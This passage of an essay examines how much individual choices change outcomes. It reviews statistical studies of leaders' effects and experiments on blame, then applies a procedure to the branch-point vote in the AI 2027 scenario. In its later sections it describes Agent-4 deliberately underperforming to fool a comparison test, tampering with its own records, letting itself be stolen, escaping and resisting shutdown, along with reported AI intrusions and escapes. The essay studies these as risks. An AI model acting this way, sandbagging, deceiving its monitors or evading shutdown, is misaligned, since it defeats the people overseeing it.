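2. Follow the consequences for a few steps, keeping everyone's aims and beliefs as they were. Check that the assumptions don't contradict one another.
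3. Ask who still wanted the original outcome, what else could have triggered it, and how long the conditions for it would have lasted.
4. Find earlier occasions when the conditions were similar but the outcome didn't follow, and look for what was different.
5. Estimate how much the event changed the probability of the outcome by that date, including everyone's reactions in both cases.
6. Ask separately whether events of this kind usually make such outcomes more likely.

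Pleiku does badly at the third step. The Vietcong were going to attack again, and the official who wanted the bombing was ready to use the next attack, so the raid probably changed the date of the campaign by weeks or months. Sarajevo does better, because the murder was almost certainly pivotal for a general war in the summer of 1914, when no other dispute was close to starting one. Its effect on whether there would be a general war by 1917 depends mainly on whether the chancellor would have accepted a weaker pretext as the generals' deadline approached. The record of 1912 and 1913 suggests that he might have kept refusing, but in those years he still had time to wait.

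## Measuring how much leaders change outcomes

Historians can only argue about how Franz Ferdinand would have influenced his government had he not been murdered. Economists and political scientists have tried to get around this problem by studying hundreds of leaders at once and asking whether outcomes change more than usual when the person in charge changes.

The obvious method is to compare results under different leaders, but a leader may simply have held the job at a good or bad time. Results such as economic growth and share prices also depend on recessions, competitors and much else. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) use two examples to ask how much credit or blame leaders deserve. The American economy grew by more than 6% a year in Harry Truman's second term, faster than under any other postwar president. The share price of the computer company Sun Microsystems fell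 from $27 to $4 after Jonathan Schwartz took over.

Economic conditions can also affect whether a leader stays in power. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom, and coups are rarer in countries that are growing fast. A weak economy may therefore be the cause of a change of leader rather than the result. To tell the two apart, researchers need to study leaders who left office for reasons unrelated to the economy.

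### Leaders who died in office

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) used deaths in office to test whether national leaders affect economic growth. It covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, of whom 105 died in office. It excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because trouble in the country may have led to the killings. Of the 77 deaths from illness or accident, most commonly heart disease, 57 had enough economic data from the surrounding years to study. A country's growth in the previous year did not help predict when its leader would die.

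For each leader's death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before and after, ignoring the year of the death. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed about as much as it did at other times in the same country, but the variance of the changes was 31% higher. The evidence is good but not overwhelming, since results this strong would turn up about 6% of the time by one of their two tests and 2% by the other if leaders had no effect. When they moved all the dates back five years as a check, the unusual changes disappeared.

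"Do Leaders Matter?" (Jones and Olken, 2005) estimates that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, that would make an economy about 16% larger than it would be under an average leader. Leaders' deaths did not raise or lower growth on average, because some countries did better under the successor and others did worse. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year after his death, though any single case could be a coincidence.

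The effect came from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats, a difference of one standard deviation between leaders changed growth by 2.1 percentage points a year, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Growth changed most clearly after the deaths of nine autocrats who ruled without political parties. Jones and Olken found no effect among 15 autocrats whose countries had parties. The groups are small, but the pattern fits their conclusion that leaders matter where other institutions are too weak to restrain them.

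Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) found in *The Personalist Penalty* that autocracies grew more slowly than democracies on average, with most of the shortfall in personalist regimes, which are built around one ruler. Dictatorships with stronger institutions grew about as fast as democracies.

Jones and Olken's method can detect a leader's influence only if the successor is different. In their model, a change of leader adds this much to the variance of the change in growth:

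added variance = 2 × *θ*² × (1 − *ρ*)

Here *θ* is the effect on growth of one standard deviation of leader quality, and *ρ* is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. If successors are always identical in quality to their predecessors, *ρ* is 1 and the added variance is zero, however much power the leaders have. The estimate of 1.5 points assumes that *ρ* is 0. If it were 0.8, the same data would imply an effect of about 3.3 points. The lack of an effect among democratic leaders could therefore mean that they have little influence over growth, or that democracies replace them with similar people.

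### Assassins who missed

In a second study, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken found a way to use assassinations after all. *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version, reports that they counted 298 serious attempts on national leaders since 1875. The attacker fired a gun or set off a bomb in each one, but only 59 leaders died.

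Jones and Olken compared successful assassination attempts on leaders with failed ones, because countries where someone tries to kill the leader differ from countries where nobody does. Apart from the choice of weapon, little about the attack or the country predicted whether the leader would survive, so the outcome was mostly luck, as it was in Sarajevo.

A country whose autocrat died was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy the next year than one whose autocrat survived. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow regular procedures, and both differences were still visible a decade or more afterward. Assassinations of democratic leaders did not change their countries' institutions.

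Part of the difference may come from the failed attempts, because an autocrat who survives an attack may crack down on the opposition, which would make democracy less likely than if nobody had attacked him. A further analysis suggested that the successful attempts mattered much more, but Jones and Olken considered it less conclusive than their main comparison.

### Shuffling the leaders

Few mayors or chief executives die in office, so Berry and Fowler developed a test that uses every leader. It starts from r², which here is the share of the variation in an outcome that can be accounted for by giving each leader their own average. The test has four steps:

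1. Calculate r² using the leaders' actual terms.
2. Shuffle the order in which the leaders of each country, company or team served, keeping the length of each term the same.
3. Calculate r² again, as if the shuffled order were the real one.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times and count how often it gives a higher r² than the actual order. That share is the p-value.

Suppose a country's economy grows by 4%, 4% and 1% in three successive years, with leader A in office for the first two and leader B for the third. Growth in each year equals the average for the leader in office, so r² is 1. The only other order of leaders puts B in the first year and A in the last two, which gives an r² of 0.25. The real order fits better, as it should if A is the better leader. With only two possible orders this could easily be luck, but real data contain hundreds of leaders.

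A high r² does not by itself show that leaders matter. In data on large American cities, mayors seem to explain 61% of the variation in employment growth. But when Berry and Fowler assigned the mayors' terms at random, the mayors still explained 61% on average. Long booms and slumps make whoever is in office look important. Comparing the real result with the shuffled ones corrects for this because shuffling leaves the booms and slumps in place.

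| Leaders | Outcome | Estimated share due to leaders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of state, all countries | Economic growth | 24% | 0.003 |
| Heads of state, lasting autocracies | Economic growth | 23% | 0.053 |
| Heads of state, lasting democracies | Economic growth | 0% | 0.506 |
| U.S. governors | Property crime | 18% | 0.038 |
| U.S. governors | Employment | 0% | 0.998 |
| U.S. mayors | Violent crime | 0% | 0.690 |
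| Chief executives | Return on assets | 0% | 0.411 |
| Chief executives | Cash holdings | 22% | 0.030 |
| Professional football coaches | Wins | 21% | 0.015 |
| Professional basketball coaches | Wins | 30% | below 0.001 |

For heads of state, the result implies that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, almost exactly what Jones and Olken had found by studying leaders' deaths. The agreement is reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses. For example, a sudden death may itself disrupt an economy, which could cause Jones and Olken's method to overstate how much leaders matter.

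Governors affected state revenue as well as crime, but not how much people in the state earned. Mayors had no detectable effect on any of the six outcomes. Leaders seem to have more influence over things they control directly, which may be why coaches have such large effects. Smith and Gray (2021), in *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*, applied the same test to earlier centuries. They found no substantial effect of European monarchs and ministers on economic growth, but a clear effect of Roman emperors on the empire's borders, especially their defense.

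### Chief executives

With data on nearly 600 large American companies, Berry and Fowler could detect leaders' effects more reliably than with their data on countries. Of nine outcomes, including investment, debt and profitability, only cash holdings varied significantly with the chief executive. Even if chief executives affected none of the nine, and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one significant result.

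Earlier studies had typically reported large effects. The nine outcomes that Berry and Fowler retested came from the best known of these, a 2003 study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar. Bertrand and Schoar used a version of r² that corrects for the number of leaders but not for trends that last several years. Even with that correction, the figure for the shuffled mayors was about 53%, so the earlier percentages for chief executives are probably much too high.

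Chief executives may still be important. For overhead spending, the estimated effect was large and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The test can also miss small effects. In simulations, it usually detected leaders who accounted for 15% of the variation in an outcome, but not leaders who accounted for 5%. Berry and Fowler also point out that companies may be good at hiring, so most chief executives perform about equally well. A company run by someone picked at random might do far worse.

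If good hiring is the explanation, the people who choose a chief executive may have more influence than the person they choose. When a board always hires the same kind of executive, each one is replaceable, but different hiring standards could change the company.

### Picking out the individuals who matter

Even if leaders matter in general, it is hard to tell which ones made a difference. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the effect of individual national leaders on economic growth since 1950. Of about 650 who served at least three years and had complete data, only about 45 had an effect that could be distinguished from zero.

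The natural way to judge a leader, average growth during their time in office, turned out to be worse than useless. In simulations where Easterly and Pennings knew each leader's true effect, this method was typically wrong by 3.2 percentage points. Assuming that every leader was equally good gave a typical error of 1.5 points. Their own method reduced it only to 1.3. It subtracts part of the growth the country had under other leaders, then shrinks what remains toward zero:

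estimated effect = *ψ* × (growth under this leader − *γ* × growth under the others)

They measure growth relative to other countries in the region in the same year. In the simulations, the average weights were 0.28 for *ψ* and 0.57 for *γ*. Suppose a country outgrew its region by 3 points a year under one leader and by 1 point under the rest. With those weights, the leader gets credit for only about 0.7 points, and the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. Longer terms and steadier economies give more precise estimates.

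Seretse Khama, Botswana's first president, had the largest significant positive effect. Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general who overthrew Haiti's elected president, had the most significant negative effect. Foreign governments responded to the coup with sanctions that crippled the economy, which means much of the damage he caused came through their reaction.

Easterly and Pennings agree with Jones and Olken that leaders' effects on growth vary more in autocracies, but growth there is also more erratic, which hides the effects of individual leaders. In the published version, *Leader value added* (2025), they conclude that leaders outside democracies are not much more likely than democratic leaders to stand out as good or bad for growth.

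The same problem arises in sports, though sports records are less noisy than economic data. Berry and Fowler simulated 10,000 football leagues in which coaches made no difference. Only five produced a record as good as Bill Belichick's over 17 seasons with the New England Patriots, so he was almost certainly better than average. But after four seasons, no coach in NFL history had a record that clearly ruled out luck. Many heads of AI companies have run a leading laboratory for only a few years, and their results are much harder to score than football games.

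The political scientist Gautam Mukunda tried to predict which leaders will matter from how they got the job. He set out his Leader Filtration Theory in a doctoral dissertation, *The paths of glory*, and later in a book, *Indispensable* (2012). He argues that organizations that evaluate candidates for years filter out unusual people, so the few finalists would make similar decisions. Someone who bypasses that process may do things nobody else in the job would have done. According to Fortune's *Does experience really count for leaders* (2012), Mukunda classes Thomas Jefferson and Neville Chamberlain as filtered, and Abraham Lincoln and Winston Churchill as unfiltered.

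WilmingtonBiz quotes Mukunda defining a leader's impact as the difference between what happened and what would have happened under the most likely alternative leader. In Big Think's *Can Leaders Be Measured Like Baseball Players?* he says that replacing a company's head with the runner-up usually changes little, but occasionally changes an enormous amount. If so, a statistical study could correctly find that chief executives have little effect on average, even if a few transform or ruin their companies. *Beyond Politics*, a chapter of his book, gives an example of each among unfiltered executives: Jamie Dimon, who in Mukunda's view saved JPMorgan Chase, and Albert Dunlap, who destroyed the appliance maker Sunbeam.

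These examples are weaker evidence than the statistical studies, because famous successes and failures are easy to fit to a theory afterward. In *The making of a stellar president* (Koch, 2012), Mukunda says that a normal politician would not have done Barack Obama's health care reform, and that Bill Clinton, whom he considers a normal politician, tried and failed. But if Clinton also tried, the outcomes may have differed because of Congress rather than the president.

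Still, the theory gives a reason to think that the heads of AI companies affect outcomes. Founders such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did not rise through a long selection process at an established company, so by Mukunda's reasoning they may differ considerably from the people who would replace them. He regards choosing such leaders as a gamble, because they are more likely to make both large mistakes and large improvements.

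### From averages to a single choice

The statistical studies compare leaders with the people who actually held the same job before or after them, and average the differences in ordinary outcomes, such as growth or profit, over many cases. They do not address whether the head of an AI company or a government will make a difference with one rare decision.

A leader's successor may not be the person who would otherwise have been in charge. Clement Attlee succeeded Churchill in 1945, but the most likely alternative to Churchill in 1940 was Lord Halifax, who was more willing to explore peace terms with Germany. Judging Churchill's decision to fight on therefore requires comparing him with Halifax. At OpenAI, Altman returned so soon after the board dismissed him that no successor had time to build a record to compare with his.

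The studies mostly measure whether replacing a leader changes outcomes, but a replaceable leader's own choice can still decide what happens. Suppose a chief executive and her deputy would both approve a dangerous launch. A study of successions would find no effect from replacing her with the deputy, but she might still prevent the launch by refusing to approve it, unless the board replaced her for refusing.

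Rare decisions with large effects can be hard to detect when averaged across many leaders. If one chief executive in 1,000 made a choice that shifted some outcome by five standard deviations for their whole time in office, and the other 999 were interchangeable, leaders would account for only about 2.4% of the variation in that outcome, too little for Berry and Fowler's test to detect reliably. The test also counts only effects that appear while the leader is in office, and the consequences of a decision about AI safety might appear later.

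The effect of a decision that affects every company would be even harder to detect. Before comparing leaders, Berry and Fowler can subtract each year's average across all the countries or companies, to remove the effects of events that affected everyone. If the head of one laboratory started a race that sped up the whole industry, this step would remove most of that effect too.

These studies are a starting point for judging such a decision. They are evidence that individuals can matter, since a single leader can change the growth of a whole country. They also suggest checking who could overrule the leader, because leaders had the largest effects where nobody could. The results for governors suggest that the head of an AI company has more influence over how the company uses a particular model next month than over when the industry as a whole reaches some level of capability. Estimating how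 likely this person is to choose differently from the likely replacement still requires evidence about the two people and the choice in front of them.

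## Checking the branch point of an AI scenario

Studies of leadership average over hundreds of people, but *AI 2027* describes a single vote by ten committee members, after which humanity either dies out or stays in control of its machines. The vote is the scenario's *branch point*, the event after which the story splits into two or more continuations. The committee members probably had much less power over the future than they seem to, and experiments on how people assign responsibility help explain why they appear so powerful.

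### Why visible decisions look decisive

Lagnado and colleagues asked 40 people to judge contestants in an imaginary game show, where each contestant had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. In some challenges every team member had to succeed, in others one success was enough, and some combined the two rules. Participants first rated how critical one contestant, player A, was to the team's result. Then they saw who had succeeded and rated how responsible A was for the result.

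Pivotality clearly affected the second rating. In one challenge, A's average responsibility was 48 out of 100 when two teammates' results would have had to change before A could affect the outcome, 58 when one would have had to change, and 82 or more when A was pivotal. A's apparent importance also affected the rating. In two challenges where A was equally far from being pivotal, the average was 31 where A seemed less critical and 54 where A seemed more critical.

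Participants sometimes gave more weight to a player's importance than to whether the player was pivotal. Suppose player A and three teammates all fail. If the team needed only one success, A was pivotal, because A's success would have been enough to win. If all four had to succeed, A was not pivotal, because the team would have lost even if A had succeeded. Participants still held A more responsible in the second case, where the team could not win without A.

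Suppose each of the four players has a 50% chance of success. If all four must succeed, A matters only when the other three succeed. If one success is enough, A matters only when the other three fail. Each of these outcomes has a 12.5% chance, so beforehand A is equally likely to be pivotal in both challenges. Yet participants rated A as much more critical when everyone had to succeed. The chance of being pivotal correlated only moderately with their ratings of importance (r = 0.62), while a rule that gave full importance to anyone whose success was necessary fitted almost perfectly (r = 0.97).

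A person whose approval a project needs is like A in the challenge that everyone must pass. She looks important because the project can't go ahead without her, even if everybody knows she will approve.

People notice backups when someone shows them how a team works. Zultan and colleagues told 83 students about a team that needed C, D and at least one of A and B to succeed. When all four failed, the students' blame for A averaged about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. When B succeeded, so that the team no longer needed A, A's average fell to about 4.5. These students knew every rule and result, whereas readers of a scenario usually see the decision and have to guess what backups existed.

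The committee also acts late in the story, and in earlier studies people often gave later events in a chain more weight. For example, if someone poisons a man who then dies in a car crash, people correctly name the crash as the cause of death, even though the poison would otherwise have killed him.

*When contributions make a difference* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) found a limit to this. In the first experiment, 41 people saw the scores of teams of three athletes who performed one after another and needed 15 points between them to qualify. When all three had the same low score and the first two had already made failure certain, the last athlete got about 2 points less blame than her teammates on a ten-point scale. When the result was still open, she got about as much blame as they did. In a second experiment the athletes didn't know one another's scores, and the difference disappeared.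 People seem to blame someone who acts late less if she knew the outcome was already settled. A 6–4 vote suggests to readers that the outcome was still open.

Finally, people blame those who decide more than those who carry the decision out. In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues (2020) gave 144 people a disguised account of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The company that made the decisions about installing a faulty rig got an average of 79 out of 100 for blame, the company that installed it 61, and the company that owned it 46. The deciding company may have been blamed more partly because it had also failed to trigger the rig's fail-safe. But the pattern fits other research that Gantman and colleagues describe. When a risky investment failed, people mostly blamed the chief executive who had chosen it, but when it succeeded, they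 shared the credit more evenly among the executive and those who had advised on it and carried it out.

None of these experiments involved a real chain of command, which Lagnado and colleagues say psychologists have hardly studied. The experiments are better evidence about why a committee vote draws attention than about how much people misjudge it.

### What had to happen before the vote

The committee could vote on Agent-4 only because someone had caught it misbehaving. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that nobody would have. In their story, Agent-4 is caught partly through bad luck. It foresees that the company might add noise to its copies and compare their work on different tasks. To make the comparison look normal, it deliberately does worse on some unrelated tasks too, but it picks the wrong ones.

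Someone also had to leak the memo, and the public had to care. After the leak, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and one in five Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House was already worried about the speed of AI progress and OpenBrain's growing power. If the public had been indifferent or the administration unworried, there might have been no decision to vote on.

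Employees without a vote may also have influenced the result. Their protests kept the CEO in his job, and a government appointee in his place might have argued for a full stop instead of a compromise. The best argument for carrying on was that the Chinese company DeepCent was two months behind. That argument would have been much weaker if DeepCent had been two years behind.

The slowdown ending attributes the committee's vote to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment. But the public is just as angry before the race vote, and the members have heard the same briefing. The race ending gives no reason for its 6–4 result. The two committees must therefore differ in some way that the story leaves out, such as how easily the members are alarmed or how much they care about public opinion. That difference would explain better than the vote why only one world slows down.

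### What had to go right afterward

The danger remains after the vote to slow down. The committee leaves Agent-4 running at first, and the researchers still have to prove that it is deceiving them. They get proof when its copies contradict one another, but the company's leaders then have to accept it, and Agent-4 has to let them shut it down.

Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but people can read its reasoning and so catch it if it plots. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent. The President makes up for this by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He effectively closes the AI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. This works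 only because the rival chief executives agree not to fight it in court.

Researchers also have to find a training method that gives the next model, Safer-2, the right goals and not just the appearance of them. Some of the people in charge fantasize about using the AI to take over the world, but none of them tries. China considers going to war over America's advantage and decides against it.

Suppose six of these steps each had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded. All six would then succeed about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The 80% figure is invented, and fairly generous for a training method nobody has found yet. A failed step needn't mean disaster, since people might find another way through, but the vote alone is far from enough to ensure safety.

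### Two endings written for different purposes

So much goes right in the slowdown ending because of how Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it. They wrote the race ending first by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for any particular result, and they scrapped the draft and started over many times. They then added a second branch to show a more hopeful outcome. For that branch, they started from the same point and looked for the most likely way humans could stay in control.

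The race ending therefore describes what would probably happen, while the slowdown ending describes how humans would probably keep control if they do keep it. Comparing the two endings can't show how much the vote matters, just as a guidebook that describes a typical boat journey and the most plausible train journey that arrives on time can't show whether trains are more punctual than boats. Measuring the vote's effect would also require an estimate of how likely humans are to stay in control after a vote to slow down, counting all the slowdowns that fail.

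The endings also differ in more than the vote. In one, the researchers' quick fixes don't work and the President turns down a treaty. In the other, the researchers make a series of discoveries and the President reorganizes the industry. The vote influences these later events, since outside experts can't examine a system they can't access. But a committee could vote to slow down and still get incompetent investigators or an uncooperative President.

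The authors think slowing down is the better choice at the branch point, but they reject many of the later choices in the slowdown ending. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), in July 2026 they instead proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by making AI companies more transparent and by spreading power across more companies and countries. In the slowdown ending, by contrast, one company ends up with half the world's AI compute.

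### The same memo with closer rivals

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with two main changes. OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down.

Once again, researchers at OpenBrain write a memo about Agent-4 and somebody leaks it. This time there is no committee to vote, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other under the supervision of the Department of Energy. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records. The President nevertheless decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy.

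OpenBrain obeys, but the order comes too late. Agent-4 had expected something like this and had already let Chinese hackers steal it. It spreads from China to other computers around the world, publishes itself online and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries accept. After an Iranian attack on an American-owned data center and nuclear threats from Russia and China, the AIs negotiate a settlement. Humanity survives but keeps only a quarter of the resources of space.

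Because competition is closer, OpenBrain could have achieved less by pausing alone. A one-company pause can delay AI development only by about the length of that company's lead, and OpenBrain's rivals would have caught up in about a month. But the rivals also make it easier to shut Agent-4 down, because America has another strong model to use, provided that model is trustworthy. Elaris had worried that AI systems with unreadable reasoning would hide bad behavior, so it put off using them until it had better tools for checking them. Its model, Elara-3, turns out to be trustworthy. Although Elaris was only in second or third place, its caution may have done more for humanity in this story than the President's order.

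Competition has mixed effects on safety in this scenario. More companies sell powerful models early, and one of those models causes four deaths in a hospital. The deaths turn the public and the government against careless AI companies months before the memo leaks. The scenario's main author gives little weight to the usual worry that rivals force each other to neglect safety, because OpenBrain devoted only 3% of its compute to alignment even in *AI 2027*, which left little to cut.

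The differences between the new scenario and *AI 2027* can't all be attributed to the two rivals, because the new scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and that the American government is somewhat more competent. The author says that the final deal could have collapsed, and that he chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to model. Writers may choose a branch for reasons unrelated to how likely it is.

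In comments published with the scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo says a flaw in the original slowdown ending is that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies." He now thinks it would probably find some way to resist. The original vote to slow down helps much less if Agent-4 can escape before anyone turns it off.

### Removing the famous people

One can also work in the opposite direction, by removing well-known people from the past and asking what would remain. One such alternative history supposes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, never talked to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to Sam Altman or to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. It also supposes that Geoffrey Hinton never became worried about AI and that nobody founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

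Neural networks still succeed in this world, though years later. Google, Microsoft and several Chinese companies develop language models and sell them as dull office software. Since nobody is talking about general intelligence, nobody spends much on making the models safe, and governments regulate only in response to individual accidents. By the time the companies discover how much better large models are, far more powerful chips are available. By about 2027 AI has caught up with the timeline of *AI 2027*, and people have had little practice at controlling it.

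In this scenario, the famous people affected when AI arrived and how seriously its developers took the risks, but AI would have arrived without them. The same people may have both sped up AI and made its developers care about safety. People who blame safety advocates for starting the AI race often overlook this, and imagine that without those advocates the same technology would have come later, with the same concern for safety.

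The exercise is a weak argument about any one person. It removes a whole movement and three companies at once, so it can't distinguish an irreplaceable founder from one whose colleagues would have started the same company. It also relies on some convenient events that have little to do with the missing people. In the scenario, for example, ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the machines for making advanced chips, has to license its technology to other firms, which helps the late surge in computing power. A historian would object to such a long chain of assumptions.

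### A procedure for checking a branch

The following steps can be used on any branch point, whether a scenario writer invented it or a company faces it:

1. Name the choice and a realistic alternative to it. Specify the outcome and a date.
2. Keep everything that happened before the choice the same under both options.
3. Count the surplus votes, and the other people who could do the same thing if this person didn't.
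4. Ask whether the decision would hold. Someone might ignore it, reverse it or get around it.
5. Work out how rivals would react to each option.
6. Repeat the exercise for people without formal power, starting from the moment when each of them had a choice.

The example is a member of OpenBrain's Oversight Committee who could vote either way. The outcome in question is that humans still control the most advanced AI at the end of 2030. Everything up to the researchers' briefing stays the same. All probabilities below are invented.

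The other nine members are divided, so there is a 20% chance her vote decides the committee's vote. If the committee votes to stop, there is a 60% chance Agent-4 is shut down permanently. Otherwise, its supporters win the next argument or it escapes. If the committee votes to continue, there is a 10% chance people change their minds and shut it down in time.

Shutting it down isn't enough, because DeepCent may build something just as dangerous and OpenBrain's next model may be no better. Humans therefore have a 40% chance of staying in control if Agent-4 goes and a 10% chance if it stays. Their overall chances are:

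- after a vote to stop: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%
- after a vote to continue: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%

The committee's decision changes the chance of human control by 15 percentage points, and the undecided member's vote changes it by 3 (20% of 15). A reader who only compared the two endings of *AI 2027* might have estimated the change at 100 points.

The whistleblower has no vote. If she leaks the memo, there is a 45% chance that the committee will stop Agent-4. If she keeps quiet, there is a 40% chance that a colleague will leak it instead, with the same effect. If nobody leaks it, there is only a 5% chance that OpenBrain will stop by itself. The total chance of a decision to stop if she keeps quiet is therefore 21% (0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 5%). Leaking the memo raises that chance by 24 percentage points, and the chance of human control by 3.6 points. She has slightly more influence than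 the committee member, even though someone else might well have leaked the memo.

Both women act through the same decision, so what happens after it doesn't affect which of them matters more. It does affect how much either of them matters, and how they compare with someone who acts by another route, such as a safety researcher at a rival company. The next table changes the assumptions about what follows the vote:

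| Situation | Chance of a lasting shutdown after a vote to stop / continue | Chance of human control with / without a shutdown | Effect of the committee's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% / 10% | 40% / 10% | 15 points |
| Agent-4 can probably escape | 25% / 5% | 40% / 10% | 6 points |
| Close rivals, all with unsafe models | 60% / 10% | 15% / 10% | 2.5 points |
| Close rivals, one with a trustworthy model | 60% / 10% | 60% / 20% | 20 points |
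| Long lead and a strong safety team | 80% / 10% | 70% / 10% | 42 points |

Competition is equally close in the third and fourth rows, but the committee's decision is worth eight times as much in the fourth. The decision's value therefore depends on both how far behind the rivals are and what they would do with the lead.

The sixth step is the easiest to forget, because people without formal power rarely appear in official accounts. According to Fortune (2026), when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face had also already reported it to law enforcement. The people who spotted the intrusion had no authority over OpenAI's models. OpenAI might have made the connection without them, in which case they affected only when it found out.

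The "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which AI company employees published later that month, is harder to judge. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the same message. It is unclear how much the employees influenced their employers, because senior executives were among the signatories and both companies had recently had AI systems escape their control. Those incidents could have persuaded managers and staff alike. To estimate the employees' influence, we would need to know what the companies would have said after the same incidents if nobody had organized the statement.

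### In defense of the branch

Scenario writers can reasonably answer that branching a story into two endings lets readers compare how different responses to the same warning might play out. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately made their scenario concrete, arguing that a scenario loses much of its value if it says only that a superhuman AI would somehow find a way to win. They explored many other branches while writing and invited readers to write their own, starting from wherever the story first seems to go wrong. For the 2026 scenario, the AI Futures Project kept the original dates because changing too many things at once "would muddy the analysis."

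The vote can also be read as a symbol of whether enough powerful people take the danger seriously in time. On that reading, the ten members represent a whole government and company leaning one way or the other, which makes the difference between the endings more believable. But if the vote symbolizes everyone's attitudes, it can't also be evidence that the people who cast it had unusual power.

Some committee votes would matter a great deal. In the last row of the table, the company is far ahead and has people who can use the time well, so the decision is worth 42 points. If the members are also evenly split, and each has a 25% chance of casting the deciding vote, one member's choice is worth more than 10 points, and few people ever have that much influence over anything so important.

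OpenBrain's committee is in a weaker position. The company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American competitors but only 2 months ahead of DeepCent. After slowing down, it regains its lead only with the President's help.
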